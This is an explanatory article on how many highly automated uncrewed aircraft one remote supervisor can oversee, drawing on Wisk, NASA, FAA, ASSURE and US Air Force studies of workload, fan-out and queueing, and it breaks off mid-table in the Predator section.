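# How many uncrewed aircraft one remote supervisor can safely oversee

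## How one person comes to oversee several aircraft

In multi-aircraft supervision, one person on the ground, the supervisor, oversees two or more highly automated uncrewed aircraft in flight at the same time. Specialists write this as a ratio, so 1:3 means one supervisor with three aircraft, and m:N means a team of m people sharing N aircraft. Small delivery drones already fly this way in limited areas under waivers and exemptions, according to *Considerations for Airspace Integration Enabling Early Multi-Aircraft (m:N) Operations* (2025), a white paper Lacher compiled for a NASA working group. Developers of pilotless cargo planes and air taxis want to do the same. Most of these aircraft fly beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS), where their operators cannot see them directly. The supervisor therefore relies on a ground control station, whose displays, controls and software show what the aircraft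 are doing and send them commands.

### One supervisor, three air taxis

Wisk's *Concept of Operations for Uncrewed Urban Air Mobility* (2022) describes a planned air taxi service in which each supervisor oversees up to three aircraft. Wisk, a subsidiary of Boeing, is developing an electric air taxi with no pilot on board. The plan assumes that each aircraft carries four to six passengers over 30 to 60 nautical miles at 110 to 120 knots, so a trip takes roughly 15 to 33 minutes.

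Suppose one supervisor is overseeing three aircraft: one climbing, one cruising and one on approach. Onboard software flies all three. A mission management system stores the route and turns it into commands, which a vehicle management system carries out. The aircraft take off and land automatically. They also steer around other traffic without waiting for permission, a function known as detect and avoid. The supervisor's work includes checking each flight plan before departure, monitoring the routes for weather or traffic, changing a route when necessary, and staying in voice contact with air traffic control.

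Now the cruising aircraft sends a fault message from its battery system. This is an off-nominal event, which is anything outside the planned flight that may need a response. Wisk's software responds first by starting a pre-programmed procedure, such as a diversion to another landing site, and notifying the supervisor. The supervisor judges whether the diversion makes sense and can override it. If the aircraft needs one person's full attention, colleagues take over the other two.

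NASA's Langley Research Center does the opposite. According to Aptima's *m:N Working Group Meeting Summary* (2025), its operators hand off the "unhealthy" aircraft so that one person can concentrate on it. Both plans depend on a colleague with time to spare, and the 1:3 ratio does not count that colleague.

If the radio link fails, the supervisor cannot override anything, and the flight depends on what the engineers built into the aircraft. In Wisk's concept, the aircraft tries to regain the link, continues along the route that air traffic control last cleared, and broadcasts transponder code 7400, which marks it as out of contact. The supervisor calls the controllers by some other means and confirms that the code is showing.

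### From flying to supervising

A pilot flying by hand sees the nose drop, pulls back on the stick, and looks again. Engineers call this cycle of fast corrections the inner control loop. In supervisory control, a computer makes these corrections and the person works outside the loop. Chancey and Politowicz (2024) use the engineer Thomas Sheridan's definition in *NASA Study*, a set of slides on interruptions in multi-vehicle work. Under this definition, the operator sets subgoals from time to time and receives information back, while the computer works continuously through its sensors and actuators.

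One person can oversee a second aircraft because supervising the first requires attention only from time to time. Hand flying takes up nearly all of a pilot's attention, but a supervisor who has just approved a new route can look at something else until the next decision is due. Researchers use the length of these gaps to estimate the largest number of vehicles one person can handle, which they call fan-out.

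The change has drawbacks. Lacher pointed out that some designs give the person no inner-loop control, only the ability to influence the flight path through high-level guidance. The supervisor then cannot take over by hand, which is the traditional last resort. The supervisor also knows less about the aircraft than a pilot on board would. Politowicz, Chancey and colleagues, in *MPATH (Measuring Performance for Autonomy Teaming with Humans) Ground Control Station*, noted that a remote operator loses the view out of the window and the feel of the aircraft's motion, and has to rely on sensor data and camera feeds that are prone to delays and dropouts. For example, a supervisor learns of a vibration only if a sensor measures it and the link delivers the reading, whereas a pilot on board would feel it.

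Three phrases are common for describing the human's position, though their definitions vary. Roughly, a person *in the loop* must act or give approval before the system proceeds. A person *on the loop* watches the system act and can step in. A person *over the loop* sets goals and limits for the whole operation without managing individual actions. The same supervisor can hold different positions during one air taxi flight: in the loop when checking the flight plan, on the loop while the software steers around traffic, and out of the loop if the link fails. Calling an operation "human on the loop" is therefore vague unless the function is also named. The phrases also come from thinking about single aircraft. They appeared in the draft of ASTM International's *Standard Guide for Exercising a Contextual Framework for Increasingly Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2026), whose task group assumed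 one pilot in command for each aircraft and did not explicitly consider one person overseeing several.

### What the ratio counts

A ratio of 1:1 means one person with one aircraft, and 1:N means one person with several, but sources differ on m:N. In the strict sense, it means that a team shares the aircraft and any aircraft can pass from one member to another. Smith, Sadler and colleagues use it this way in *A Cognitive Walkthrough of Multiple Drone Delivery Operations*. They see the advantage as flexibility, since a team can absorb a sudden peak of work or pass an aircraft to a specialist. Lacher, however, uses m:N for any arrangement with two or more aircraft in the air, including one person working alone, and ASTM International uses it for a single operator.

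The difference matters when an aircraft has a problem. Suppose three supervisors oversee twelve aircraft. If each works alone at 1:4 and one aircraft needs its supervisor's undivided attention, nobody is watching that supervisor's other three. If they work as a team, the other two supervisors can take those three aircraft, but one of them then has five and the other six. A team that normally runs at 1:4 therefore needs people who can manage 1:6 for a while.

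N should also mean aircraft in flight at the same moment, which is easily confused with other counts. For example, a delivery company might have 60 drones, each of which flies for 20 minutes and then spends 40 minutes on the ground for charging and loading. At steady demand, 20 drones are in the air, so at 1:10 the company needs two supervisors on duty. It opens for 14 hours a day, which requires 28 hours of supervision. If each person can spend six hours of a shift at the screen, five people have to come in each day. The company could truthfully report 30 drones per supervisor on duty, 12 drones per supervisor employed that day, or 10 drones in flight per supervisor. Only the last figure bears on whether a person can keep up, while the other two are relevant to costs.

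Even a count of aircraft in flight leaves out some of the supervisors' work. Wisk's supervisors check flight plans before departure, so an aircraft still on its pad can take up their attention without adding to N. The ratio also excludes other staff at Wisk's operations centre, including fleet managers, who schedule and dispatch the aircraft and replan when weather disrupts the day, and hospitality staff, who look after passengers remotely.

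### Remote pilot, supervisor, flight coordinator

Job titles do not reliably indicate who does what. For small drones, the *remote pilot in command* is the person ultimately responsible for the safe conduct of a flight, whether or not that person operates the controls. Wisk's supervisor is the pilot in command of each assigned aircraft but does not work as a remote pilot, because the piloting is automatic. Lacher uses "pilot" for whoever has command authority, and adds that this person may not need the training or licence of today's pilots.

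In August 2025, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed Part 108, a rule for routine BVLOS flights that would add another job title in the United States, the *flight coordinator*. Ryan reported in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (2026) that the final version was still under federal review on 3 December 2026, four days before its statutory deadline. The drone-software vendor AirData describes the flight coordinator as someone who monitors flights in real time, steps in when needed, and can oversee more than one aircraft, which is close to what Wisk calls a supervisor. The proposal also includes an *operations supervisor*, which is a different job from watching particular aircraft. The training company Pilot Institute compares this role to a chief of operations, with final authority over the safety of all the company's flights.

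Whatever the titles, it is difficult to settle who answers for what. In a talk that Aptima summarised, Lacher separated authority (the power to decide) from responsibility (the duty to see a task through) and accountability (the obligation to answer for what happened). Designers can delegate authority to software, but only people and organisations can be accountable. Chancey and Politowicz conclude that when software has the authority and a person keeps the responsibility, the person has to monitor the software. This is tedious with one aircraft, and with ten it may be more than anyone can do unless the software also helps with the monitoring.

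### Workload and situation awareness

Researchers who test supervision ratios mostly measure two things about the supervisor. One is *workload*, the mental effort a task demands. They usually measure it with NASA's Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire on which people rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration.

*Situation awareness* is knowing what the aircraft are doing, what it means and what will happen next. The engineer Mica Endsley split it into three levels: perception, comprehension and projection. Perception is noticing that a drone has 30 percent of its battery left. Comprehension is realising that this is too little for this stage of the trip, which a supervisor may fail to do even when a display shows the number. Projection is seeing, in time to act, that the drone will run short before it reaches its base.

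Less work does not always mean better awareness. Chancey and Politowicz warn that awareness can fall under heavy workload, when tasks compete for attention, and also under light workload, when people grow bored or complacent. A supervisor whose aircraft are reliable and need little attention may report a comfortable workload but have only a vague idea of where the aircraft are.

Overseeing several aircraft adds the work of switching between them. Smith and colleagues cite laboratory findings that people respond more slowly and make more errors just after switching tasks, though a cue before the switch may reduce these effects. Interruptions probably hurt performance too, because memory of the original task fades in the meantime and people often fail to notice what changed while they looked away. The multi-vehicle evidence on interruptions is mixed. In one experiment that Chancey and Politowicz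 list, students who were interrupted while watching up to three vehicles understood the situation less well than uninterrupted students but perceived the basic facts about as accurately. Other experiments on the same list found no significant effect on awareness.

Off-nominal events strain both measures, and the number of aircraft does not show how much. Engineers plan for many such events in advance, and an event together with its planned response is called a *contingency*. Smith and colleagues took ten experienced aviators through slides of a food delivery service in San Diego, with one operator for nine drones. In one scenario with this 1:9 ratio, a battery failed on a single drone and a backup took over automatically. In another with the same ratio, a sudden airspace closure affected four drones within minutes, and the operator had to choose between rerouting them, moving points on their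 routes and calling them back to base.

### Three kinds of operation

Supervisors of small delivery drones have the least talking to do. In the San Diego scenarios, the drones stay below 400 feet on preprogrammed trips of about 20 minutes. Air traffic control does not manage this system, so nobody radios the supervisor with instructions for individual drones. Instead, drone operators share their flight plans through a network of service companies, which checks for conflicts before take-off. The supervisor's remaining tasks are to watch the airspace, look ahead for traffic and hazards, and deal with contingencies.

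Large cargo aircraft get calls from air traffic controllers. Reliable Robotics, for example, plans to fly uncrewed cargo planes from the runways that crewed aircraft use. Large uncrewed aircraft today mostly fly under instrument flight rules, so controllers keep them apart from other traffic, and the pilot talks to the controllers directly and follows their clearances. Controllers divide the sky into sectors, each with its own radio frequency. A supervisor with three cargo planes in three sectors may therefore hear from three controllers, possibly at once, each expecting a prompt answer. Lacher's white paper raises the possibility that the supervisor will miss a call or confuse one aircraft with another.

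In an interview with Uncrewed Systems Technology (2024), Lacher said that an air traffic controller with 15 or more flights is managing a single chunk of airspace. A remote supervisor with flights in several sectors has to keep a separate picture of each. Converting spoken instructions to text would not solve this, because a pilot who receives an instruction also judges whether it is safe to follow.

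The working group discussed several ways around the problem but didn't recommend any. Better sensors and automation might let aircraft keep clear of traffic themselves, as pilots do by eye under visual flight rules, so that routine radio calls are no longer needed. A company could assign one supervisor to each sector, so that each supervisor talks to one controller, but then every aircraft would change supervisor at every boundary and the company would have to staff every sector its aircraft might enter. Or an aircraft could leave a busy airport at 1:1, join a group sharing one supervisor in simpler airspace, and return to 1:1 before landing. The ratio would then change with the phase of flight, so a single figure for the aircraft would be misleading.

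Air taxis make short, low flights in busy controlled airspace. Wisk expects its supervisors to speak with air traffic control, and hopes to limit that workload with conflict-free flight plans, digital clearances and automatic frequency changes. Because air taxis carry passengers, supervisors must also plan for medical emergencies on board. Electric air taxis have little capacity to hover or take a longer route, which limits how long a problem can wait while the supervisor deals with another aircraft.

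A ratio that works in one of these settings is therefore weak evidence about another. A supervisor of nine delivery drones may have no radio calls to handle, while a supervisor of nine cargo planes could have to monitor nine frequencies. According to Aptima's summary of the July 2025 meeting, two pilots flew 600 drones in a European light show, working with four observers and a project manager, while the highest ratio for agricultural spraying in New Zealand was 1:3. At the same meeting, Julie Adams of Oregon State University, who had studied pilots at the drone company Wing, reported that communication demands changed workload more than the number of aircraft did. The working group has since changed its name from m:N to Routine Autonomous Multi-Aircraft Operations, and Commercial UAV News reported that it no longer focuses only on the ratio.

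## Calculating how many aircraft one person can handle

Calculations of how many aircraft one supervisor can handle start from how often an aircraft needs attention and how long the supervisor spends on it each time, because the number of aircraft is a poor guide to the supervisor's work. The simplest calculation is fan-out, which researchers first developed for people overseeing ground robots.

### Fan-out and the cost of waiting

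Fan-out depends on two quantities. *Neglect time* is how long an aircraft can safely fly without attention, and *interaction time* is how long the supervisor needs to deal with it when it requires attention. Suppose a delivery drone flies for nine minutes before it needs a decision, and the supervisor takes one minute to make the decision and send the command. During those nine minutes the supervisor can do the same for nine other drones, which makes ten in all. As a formula:

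fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

Fan-out rises when better automation lengthens the gaps between decisions or better controls shorten the decisions. In this example, either doubling the neglect time to 18 minutes or halving the interaction time to 30 seconds gives a fan-out of 19.

Ten drones fit only if they need help in perfect rotation and the supervisor notices every request immediately. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, argued that real supervision includes waits that this formula leaves out. An aircraft waits while the supervisor works out what is wrong and what to do about it (interaction wait). It waits while the supervisor finishes with another aircraft (queueing wait). It also waits when it needs attention and the supervisor has not noticed, because of a loss of situation awareness. The interaction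 wait is already part of the interaction time, so only the other two change the formula:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + queueing wait + awareness wait) + 1

If a delivery drone that needs a decision waits 90 seconds for the supervisor to notice and another 30 seconds while the supervisor finishes something else, the denominator grows from 60 seconds to 180, and fan-out drops from ten to four. Eliminating the 30-second wait would raise fan-out only to 4.6, whereas eliminating the delay in noticing would raise it to seven.

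To measure such waits, Cummings and Mitchell gave 12 people, most of them cadets or military officers, four simulated aircraft on a mission to destroy air defences. The aircraft flew themselves, and the participants revised the routes and schedules when the situation changed. Three people used each of four displays: a text table of the schedule, a colour-coded timeline, a timeline with computer recommendations for spreading out busy periods, and a timeline with software that armed and fired the weapons unless the person objected within 30 seconds.

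Lost awareness caused most of the delay. The awareness wait averaged 263.7 seconds, compared with 81.5 seconds for the interaction wait and 35.0 seconds for the queueing wait. Typically, a participant forgot to fire at a target and left the aircraft circling, or let an aircraft fly into a threat area without trying to redirect it. Lost awareness made up 63 percent of all waiting in sessions with seven replanning events and 72 percent in sessions with 13.

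When the formula included the waits from the busier sessions, predicted capacity fell by 36 to 67 percent, depending on the display. Even the most automated version, whose software armed and fired by itself, lost 36 percent. The computer recommendations backfired because people who had them became absorbed in perfecting the schedule, overlooked aircraft that needed attention, and then faced long queues.

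These percentages are rough, since only three people used each display. The simulation ran several times faster than real time, so the waits in seconds do not apply to a real fleet. The researchers recorded a loss of awareness whenever an aircraft had a problem and the participant was doing nothing, which would include times when the participant was sitting still and thinking.

The revised formula counts the time before anyone notices a problem as time the supervisor spent working, although the supervisor may have been idle. The result is therefore better read as a penalty for neglect than as a measure of how much work fits into an hour. The waits also depend on the size of the fleet. Participants had four aircraft, and the queues would presumably have been longer with eight. Cummings and Mitchell offered the formula only as an upper limit, not as an exact prediction of how many vehicles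 a person could control.

### Why delay climbs before a person is fully busy

At the plain fan-out, the supervisor has no spare time. Each delivery drone in the example takes one minute of the supervisor's time in every ten, so ten drones take all of it. Researchers call the share of time a person spends on tasks *utilisation*, and several studies that Cummings and Mitchell cite found significantly worse performance above 70 percent. By that standard the supervisor should have at most seven drones, even before counting any waits.

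Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, explains why a supervisor needs this margin. Requests arrive at some average rate, and each takes some average time to deal with. Multiplying the two gives the utilisation: three requests a minute at 15 seconds each keep a person busy for 45 seconds in every 60, or 75 percent of the time. In the standard model for one person, which specialists write as M/M/1, requests arrive at random and vary at random in length. The average wait before the person turns to a request is then:

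wait = service time × utilisation ÷ (1 − utilisation)

At 50 percent utilisation, the average wait before a request is dealt with equals the average time it takes to deal with one. At 80 percent the wait is four times as long, at 90 percent nine times, and at 95 percent 19 times. The wait climbs steeply because a supervisor can't save up idle time. If nothing happens for two minutes and then four requests arrive together, three of them still have to wait. A busier supervisor has fewer gaps to catch up, so the next group of requests often arrives before the last one has cleared.

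*A Queuing Theory Approach to Pilot-Controller Coordination for m:N Operations*, by Saephan and Sadler of NASA's Ames Research Center, applies this model to the radio calls of air taxi pilots. They took the length of the calls from an earlier experiment in which 12 licensed pilots managed four or twelve simulated air taxis between San Jose and San Francisco. A northbound flight needed seven calls to controllers, such as requests to depart or to cross the airspace around San Francisco's airport. The researchers timed 1,075 recorded exchanges, which averaged 14.6 seconds with four aircraft and 13.6 seconds with twelve.

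They estimated call lengths for the fleet sizes in between, then simulated 1,000 half-hour periods for every size from four to twelve.

| Aircraft per pilot | Share of time on calls | Average wait before a call | Longest queue in a period (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28% | 5.8 seconds | 1.4 calls |
| 6 | 42% | 10.4 seconds | 2.1 calls |
| 8 | 55% | 17.5 seconds | 2.9 calls |
| 10 | 68% | 29.5 seconds | 3.9 calls |
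| 12 | 80% | 56.3 seconds | 5.3 calls |

Increasing the fleet from four aircraft to twelve made the average wait almost ten times as long, and increasing it from ten to twelve nearly doubled the wait. In one period with twelve aircraft, the simulated pilot handled calls for eleven and a half minutes without a break.

Earlier research suggests that performance also suffers when people are busy less than 40 percent of the time. Saephan and Sadler therefore treat 40 to 70 percent as the effective range, which corresponds to six to ten aircraft. That is not a safe ratio for air taxis, because the pilot in the model only talks on the radio, and checking routes, watching the weather and dealing with faults would also take time. In the earlier experiment, pilots with twelve aircraft rated their workload close to the top of the NASA-TLX scale, and even with four they often made mistakes such as using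 the wrong call sign or frequency.

The simulated pilot also moves from one call to the next instantly, which the researchers describe as a best case. If a pilot with ten aircraft needed three extra seconds per call to work out which aircraft was which, the formula would give a utilisation of 82 percent instead of 68, and an average wait of nearly 80 seconds instead of 30.

A busy pilot also recovers slowly from an interruption. Suppose the pilot has to leave the radio for five minutes to deal with a battery fault. On NASA's figures, about six calls pile up with four aircraft, and the pilot clears them in about two minutes. With 12 aircraft, about 17 calls pile up, and clearing the backlog takes about 20 minutes because new calls keep coming.

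### Six security drones and their deadlines

A drone in the path of a light aircraft has to get out of the way within seconds, so average waits are of little use. *Final Report for Piloting Multiple, Simultaneous UAS BVLOS* (Ljungren, 2023) describes a study for the FAA in which the engineering company Anzen Unmanned and the security-drone company Asylon examined whether one person could meet every deadline. In the study, the *remote operator* is the person who oversees the drones, and the "supervisor" is a second person in the control room who watches over one or more remote operators and can take over their aircraft.

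The drones were small multicopters of the same model, each patrolling its own site. They automatically took off, followed their routes, landed, and turned back when the control link failed or the battery ran low. The remote operator monitored all of them, watched their video for security problems, and had to be ready to take control at any time.

The team began by dividing a single drone's flight into modes, such as launch, cruise and landing, and each mode into tasks. Experienced crew members estimated how long a task took where the flight manual and training material did not give a time. Some tasks repeat. For example, while a drone descends to avoid another aircraft, the operator has to check on it every ten seconds, and each check takes two seconds. Other tasks start with an event and have a deadline. The model allowed nine seconds for responding to a traffic alert: five to take in the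 alert, two to order a descent and two for the change of mode. The operator could do only one task at a time and had to restart any task that an alert interrupted.

Next, the team merged several drones' timelines into one and rearranged any tasks that clashed. This is close to the reasoning behind fan-out. If each descending drone needs two seconds of attention in every ten, an operator could check on at most five, with no time left for anything else. The result also depends on the order of the tasks. The team had the operator finish the preflight checks on all the drones before launching the first. During a launch or landing, the operator would alternate between that drone and quick scans of the others. Whenever a drone changed mode, the operator would scan every cruising drone in full.

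They then added drones until the operator could no longer complete every check on time. For this system and mission, the limit was six. Routine scanning set that limit, because with more than six drones the operator could not check each one's instruments, airspace and weather as often as the safety analysis required. Ljungren noted that the number would be different with other automation or another mission.

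In May 2023, seven remote operators tried the system in a simulator with up to six drones. The team ran 26 scenarios as 52 test cases, with problems that included lost links, low batteries, high winds, a failed monitor and an operator who could not continue. Ljungren reported no potential safety issues. Even if the 52 cases had been independent trials, finding no issues would still be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 6 percent at 95 percent confidence, which is far too high for routine flying.

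Flight tests followed in June with two remote operators and 17 scenarios. Real drones made 47 flights and simulated drones made 40, for a total of about 25 flight hours. At most three real drones were in the air at once, two at an airport in Rome, New York, and one next to Asylon's headquarters in Pennsylvania.

Ljungren concluded that one operator could safely fly six drones, but the 1:6 ratio does not count the safety pilots or the control-room supervisor. A safety pilot stood near each real drone to inspect it and watch the sky, and these pilots warned the operator about two approaching aircraft that the automatic avoidance did not cover. The supervisor could also take over a drone from the operator, and did so in one security scenario, leaving the operator with five.

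After each scenario, the crew rated their workload on the NASA-TLX, which runs from 0 to 100. The median score was 23. Ljungren cited a 2015 review by Grier in which the median for air traffic control tasks was 52. However, the 23 is weak evidence about the workload of overseeing six drones, because it pools the remote operators with the control-room supervisors and the safety pilots, and people in both supporting roles said they were sometimes bored.

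The highest score was 87, which Ljungren treated as an outlier. It came from a scenario with six drones and simultaneous traffic alerts at three sites. The operator took 24.7 seconds to respond to one of these alerts, well over the nine seconds in the model. The team had planned for two alerts at once and thought three would be extremely unlikely at sites away from airports. The drones still stayed well clear of the other aircraft.

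The average response to the ten traffic alerts that the team timed took 3.9 seconds, well within the limit. But that average includes the drones' automatic responses, so it does not measure human reaction time. For other problems, the team had data on only two low batteries, two lost links and one radar failure. One of the lost-link timings was unreliable because the operator was talking to someone else when the drone turned back.

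Two remote operators are also too few to separate the difficulty of the task from differences between the operators. One had about 600 hours of civil drone flying and 500 hours of video gaming. The other, who reported a lower workload, had about 35 hours of civil drone flying, 10,000 hours of gaming and two years' experience with military drones. Ljungren suggested that the gaming and military experience might explain the lower workload. But the operator who reported the higher workload had also served as a supervisor during the simulator tests, and so had less practice as an operator.

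The interviews and observations revealed problems that a timeline of tasks does not show. Communication was the most common difficulty, because the operator had to talk with up to six safety pilots during an intense 45 minutes. Alerts sounded so often during routine checks that they distracted the crew and made the operators less sensitive to alerts about real problems. After the flight tests, the team added a requirement that operators be able to mute an alert once they had acknowledged it.

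On a few occasions, an operator also overlooked a drone's switch to its return mode and failed to resume the operation. These lapses resemble the awareness waits that Cummings and Mitchell measured. The timelines leave out such lapses because in a timeline the operator always starts a task when it is due.

### A model with 100 delivery drones

The FAA also paid for simulations of much larger fleets. *Establish Pilot Proficiency Requirements* (2022), from the university alliance ASSURE, modelled one supervisor with up to 100 delivery drones. The simulations used IMPRINT Pro, a US Army program that works through a person's tasks and adds up the workload at each moment.

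By default, the program adds the same amount of workload for every extra drone, so 100 drones count as ten times as much work as ten. The researchers considered this unrealistic for drones that fly themselves, because the supervisor mostly scans a display. They found no suitable data on people overseeing more than about 10 to 15 drones, so they drew on visual search research and chose a curve in which workload grows with the logarithm of the number of drones. Each doubling then adds the same amount of work, so going from 50 drones to 100 adds as much as going from five to ten.

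The team ran 8,875 trials with different fleet sizes, launch patterns, shifts and breaks. Fleet size and the number of drones launched at once had the largest effects on workload, but most effects were small or absent. The length of shifts and breaks made no significant difference.

The figure of 100 drones was an input to the model, not a limit it calculated, so this does not show that one person can oversee that many. The researchers also chose a curve that made workload level off as the fleet grew. The simulated supervisor was responsible only for the flight to and from the customer, not for take-off, delivery or landing.

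Further runs simulated a drone losing its link, two aircraft colliding, or an emergency closing part of the airspace. Workload rose only slightly when the supervisor could pass the affected drone directly to a specialist colleague, and rose more when the supervisor had to deal with a lost link or a collision alone. The airspace emergency mostly reduced workload, because grounded drones no longer needed watching. A low workload score in this model can therefore occur during an emergency because the supervisor has few drones left to watch.

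The same program's results for firefighting were very different. Some drones drop burning spheres along a ridge to start controlled fires while others keep watch, and the supervisor has to coordinate them with each other and with the crew. The simulated supervisor was often overloaded with only four drones. Based on their experience in the field, the researchers thought the simulation overestimated the workload. They had planned an experiment with real people but dropped it in 2021 to do more modelling, so they could not test either the delivery or the firefighting results.

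### Where the assumptions fail

All of these calculations assume that problems are largely independent, so trouble with one aircraft doesn't make trouble with another more likely. That is reasonable for a worn motor, but not when a storm or network outage affects the whole fleet at once. Routine calls also come in clusters. In simulations by Saephan and Sadler, this clustering often made queues longer during the periods when the pilot was least busy overall than during typical periods.

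Waiting can also create new work. A drone that has circled for three minutes because nobody responded may now also have a low battery, so the supervisor has two problems to solve. In the queueing formula, however, a long wait does not affect how many requests arrive next.

The calculations also require knowing how long each task takes. NASA had good figures for radio calls, which are short and follow a script, though the researchers excluded 42 exchanges that broke the pattern, for example because the pilot forgot to repeat the controller's instruction. The calls varied less in length than the M/M/1 model assumes, so the model somewhat overestimates waits for routine radio work. Faults are much less predictable. In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, the interaction wait averaged 81.5 seconds with a standard deviation of 57.6, and each unusually long case delays all the aircraft queued behind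 it.

The fault rate is even less certain. Industry experts told ASSURE to expect about one unexpected event per drone per week, and said the drone would handle most of them by itself. At that rate, a company with 7,000 drones would have about 1,000 events a day. But ASSURE had no data from actual operations to check the estimate against.

The weakest assumption is that the person's performance stays constant. Pilots in NASA's radio data made slightly shorter calls when they had more aircraft, so interaction time depends on the size of the fleet. In the Anzen and Asylon flight tests, control-room supervisors with little to do became complacent and reacted more slowly when something went wrong. ASSURE tried to account for tiredness by giving its simulated supervisor less sleep over four nights. This had a negligible effect on workload for the delivery drones, and the researchers suspected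 that they should have looked at how long tasks took instead.

People may also change how they supervise as the fleet grows. In *FleetScape*, Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026) gave six professional pilots a headset that displays a fleet of simulated inspection drones on a miniature 3D map. With five to ten drones, the pilots could keep track of the fleet and control it effectively. With more than ten, up to the maximum of 15, they shifted towards reacting to whichever drone had a problem. A fan-out based on how long the pilots took with five drones would therefore be unreliable for 15.

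## What military programmes found

The US Air Force wanted one person to oversee several drones because demand for drone patrols was growing faster than its supply of pilots. It tested the idea with cadets in a simulator, and in 2006, during the Iraq war, it began assigning several armed Predators to one pilot.

### Cadets with three and five aircraft

In *Managing Multiple Uninhabited Aerial Vehicles*, Nelson, Lefebvre and Andre (2004) had 24 Air Force Academy cadets supervise three simulated aircraft in one eight-minute trial and five in another. The aircraft flew themselves. One screen showed their routes on a map, and the other showed a queue of photographs they had taken. The cadets had five tasks, in order of priority: identify unknown aircraft, accept or reject route changes proposed by the computer, pick out enemy tanks in the photographs, respond to a warning light, and count symbols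 on the map. Before starting, they had to practise until they made no mistakes.

| Measure | 3 aircraft | 5 aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Time to identify an unknown aircraft | 8.5 seconds | 11.9 seconds |
| Time to decide on a route change | 6.1 seconds | 7.7 seconds |
| Enemy tanks correctly identified | 92% | 92% |
| Warning lights handled correctly | 91% | 71% |

The cadets did about as well on the tank task with five aircraft as with three, but the photographs for that task waited in a queue. Warning lights gave them only ten seconds to respond, and the share they failed to handle rose from 9 percent with three aircraft to 29 percent with five. Identifying unknown aircraft took 40 percent longer with five, even though it was their top priority. The cadets also rated their workload much higher and their situation awareness lower.

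This does not establish that the limit is between three and five. An earlier experiment with the same simulator compared two aircraft with four, and the number made a significant difference only in combination with other variables. The cadets also worked in a quiet room, and none of their aircraft developed a fault. Nelson and colleagues suspected that a fire or a missile hit would change the results enough to justify only two or three aircraft per supervisor, but did not test this.

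### Decision aids that helped and hurt

Software that warns of busy periods might let a supervisor handle more aircraft. The MIT experiment behind the wait-time formula included such an aid, but it distracted people from aircraft that needed attention. *The Impact of Intelligent Aiding for Multiple Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Schedule Management*, by Cummings, Brzezinski and Lee, traces the distraction to the aid's design and describes a second experiment with a redesigned aid.

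The original aid searched the next 15 minutes of the schedule for moments when two or more of the four aircraft would need the supervisor at the same time. It highlighted those moments, dimmed everything else on the timeline, and recommended postponing a particular target. Postponing one target often created a new clash later, and the predictions became less reliable further ahead. When the mission changed often, people with this aid scored significantly worse than people with a plain timeline.

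Part of the trouble was that operators had to request each postponement, and they often asked again after a refusal. The highlighting also drew their attention to clashes rather than late arrivals, which were more serious but much harder to see on the display. A late arrival meant that they would certainly miss the target, while a clash only meant that they might be too busy to attack it.

For the second experiment, the researchers replaced the highlighting with a dashed outline and added a small diagram for each aircraft. Triangles grew from the diagram when the aircraft had a clash or would arrive late, and people could preview the effects of a postponement before requesting it. Fifteen people took part, in three groups. One group saw the effects on the aircraft concerned only, one saw the effects on all four aircraft, and one had no diagram.

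The people who saw one aircraft at a time performed best and maintained their situation awareness when the mission became busier. Those who saw the effects on all four did no better than those without a diagram. They switched the preview on and off about twice as often, apparently because they had trouble telling what had changed. The size of the benefit is uncertain because so few people used each display, but the result shows that giving a supervisor more information about the whole fleet can cancel the benefit of a useful aid.

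The Air Force Research Laboratory found other ways automation could slow operators down. *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles* (Ruff and Calhoun, 2013) summarises several years of its simulator studies. In one, people planned routes for one or three aircraft with different amounts of help from software that sometimes made mistakes. They took longer when the software did most of the planning, because they spent the time checking its answers. This checking increased the interaction time used to calculate fan-out, which the automation should have reduced.

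In another study, participants first assigned new photography tasks to the aircraft and then rerouted the aircraft to carry them out. They finished both steps faster when the steps had similar levels of automation than when one was highly automated and the other mostly manual. Similar levels also worked better in a follow-up with a heavier workload. Ruff and Calhoun attributed the difference to mode errors, in which a person acts on a mistaken belief about what the software is set to do. Automating one more task can therefore slow a supervisor down if related tasks remain manual.

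The laboratory had more success helping people switch between aircraft. Normally the picture jumps from one aircraft's camera to another's. The researchers instead made the view appear to fly up from the first location and down into the second. This delayed the new picture by several seconds but helped people decide where to point the camera once the picture appeared.

### One pilot, four Predators

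The Predator was a surveillance aircraft that could carry two missiles and stay airborne for more than 24 hours. Its crew worked at a ground control station, often thousands of miles away. The pilot flew the aircraft, a sensor operator pointed the cameras, and a mission intelligence coordinator dealt with the people who wanted the pictures.

The Air Force tested a multi-aircraft control station over southern Nevada in September 2005, after six months of preparing training and safety plans. According to Nellis Air Force Base's *Nellis unit incorporates newest Predator control system*, the system became operational in March 2006. One pilot could attack a target with one Predator while keeping three others near fixed targets. By the time of the announcement, pilots in training had progressed to three aircraft and expected to reach four by January 2007.

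The four aircraft shared a pilot and a ground control station, but each kept its own sensor operator. *Architecture Based Workload Analysis of UAS Multi-Aircraft Control* (McGrogan and Schneider, 2011) describes a crew plan in which each aircraft also kept its own intelligence coordinator. Four Predators with a shared pilot need nine people at a time, compared with 12 for separate crews, so the 1:4 ratio cuts the number of pilots by 75 percent but the total crew by only 25 percent.

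The sensor operators also took over some of the flying. During routine surveillance with the prototype station, the pilot could assign a sensor operator a block of airspace and let that person direct the aircraft within it. This freed the pilot for other work, but the sensor operator lacked a pilot's full training. If the aircraft then had an emergency, the pilot might not know enough about its situation to take over smoothly.

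McGrogan, an Air Force major, and Schneider, a civilian employee, estimated the pilot's workload for their master's thesis. They used IMPRINT Pro, the Army program that ASSURE later used for delivery drones, and ten experienced Predator pilots checked the task times. The program scores how much each task demands of a person's eyes, ears, hands and thinking, then adds a penalty when simultaneous tasks need the same capacity. When three chat messages arrived while the pilot was manoeuvring one aircraft, the score was 105.8, of which 72.2 was the penalty.

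The researchers set the overload threshold at 60, roughly the score that a pilot exceeded a tenth of the time when flying one Predator on a demanding mission, such as following a vehicle. Pilots said they could manage such missions but had to pass some communication to colleagues. A score above 60 therefore means that work has to wait or go to someone else, not necessarily that the pilot will fail.

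They then simulated shifts of routine surveillance, with and without an urgent event of about 30 minutes involving one aircraft.

| Aircraft per pilot | Time above threshold, routine shift | Time above threshold, one urgent event |
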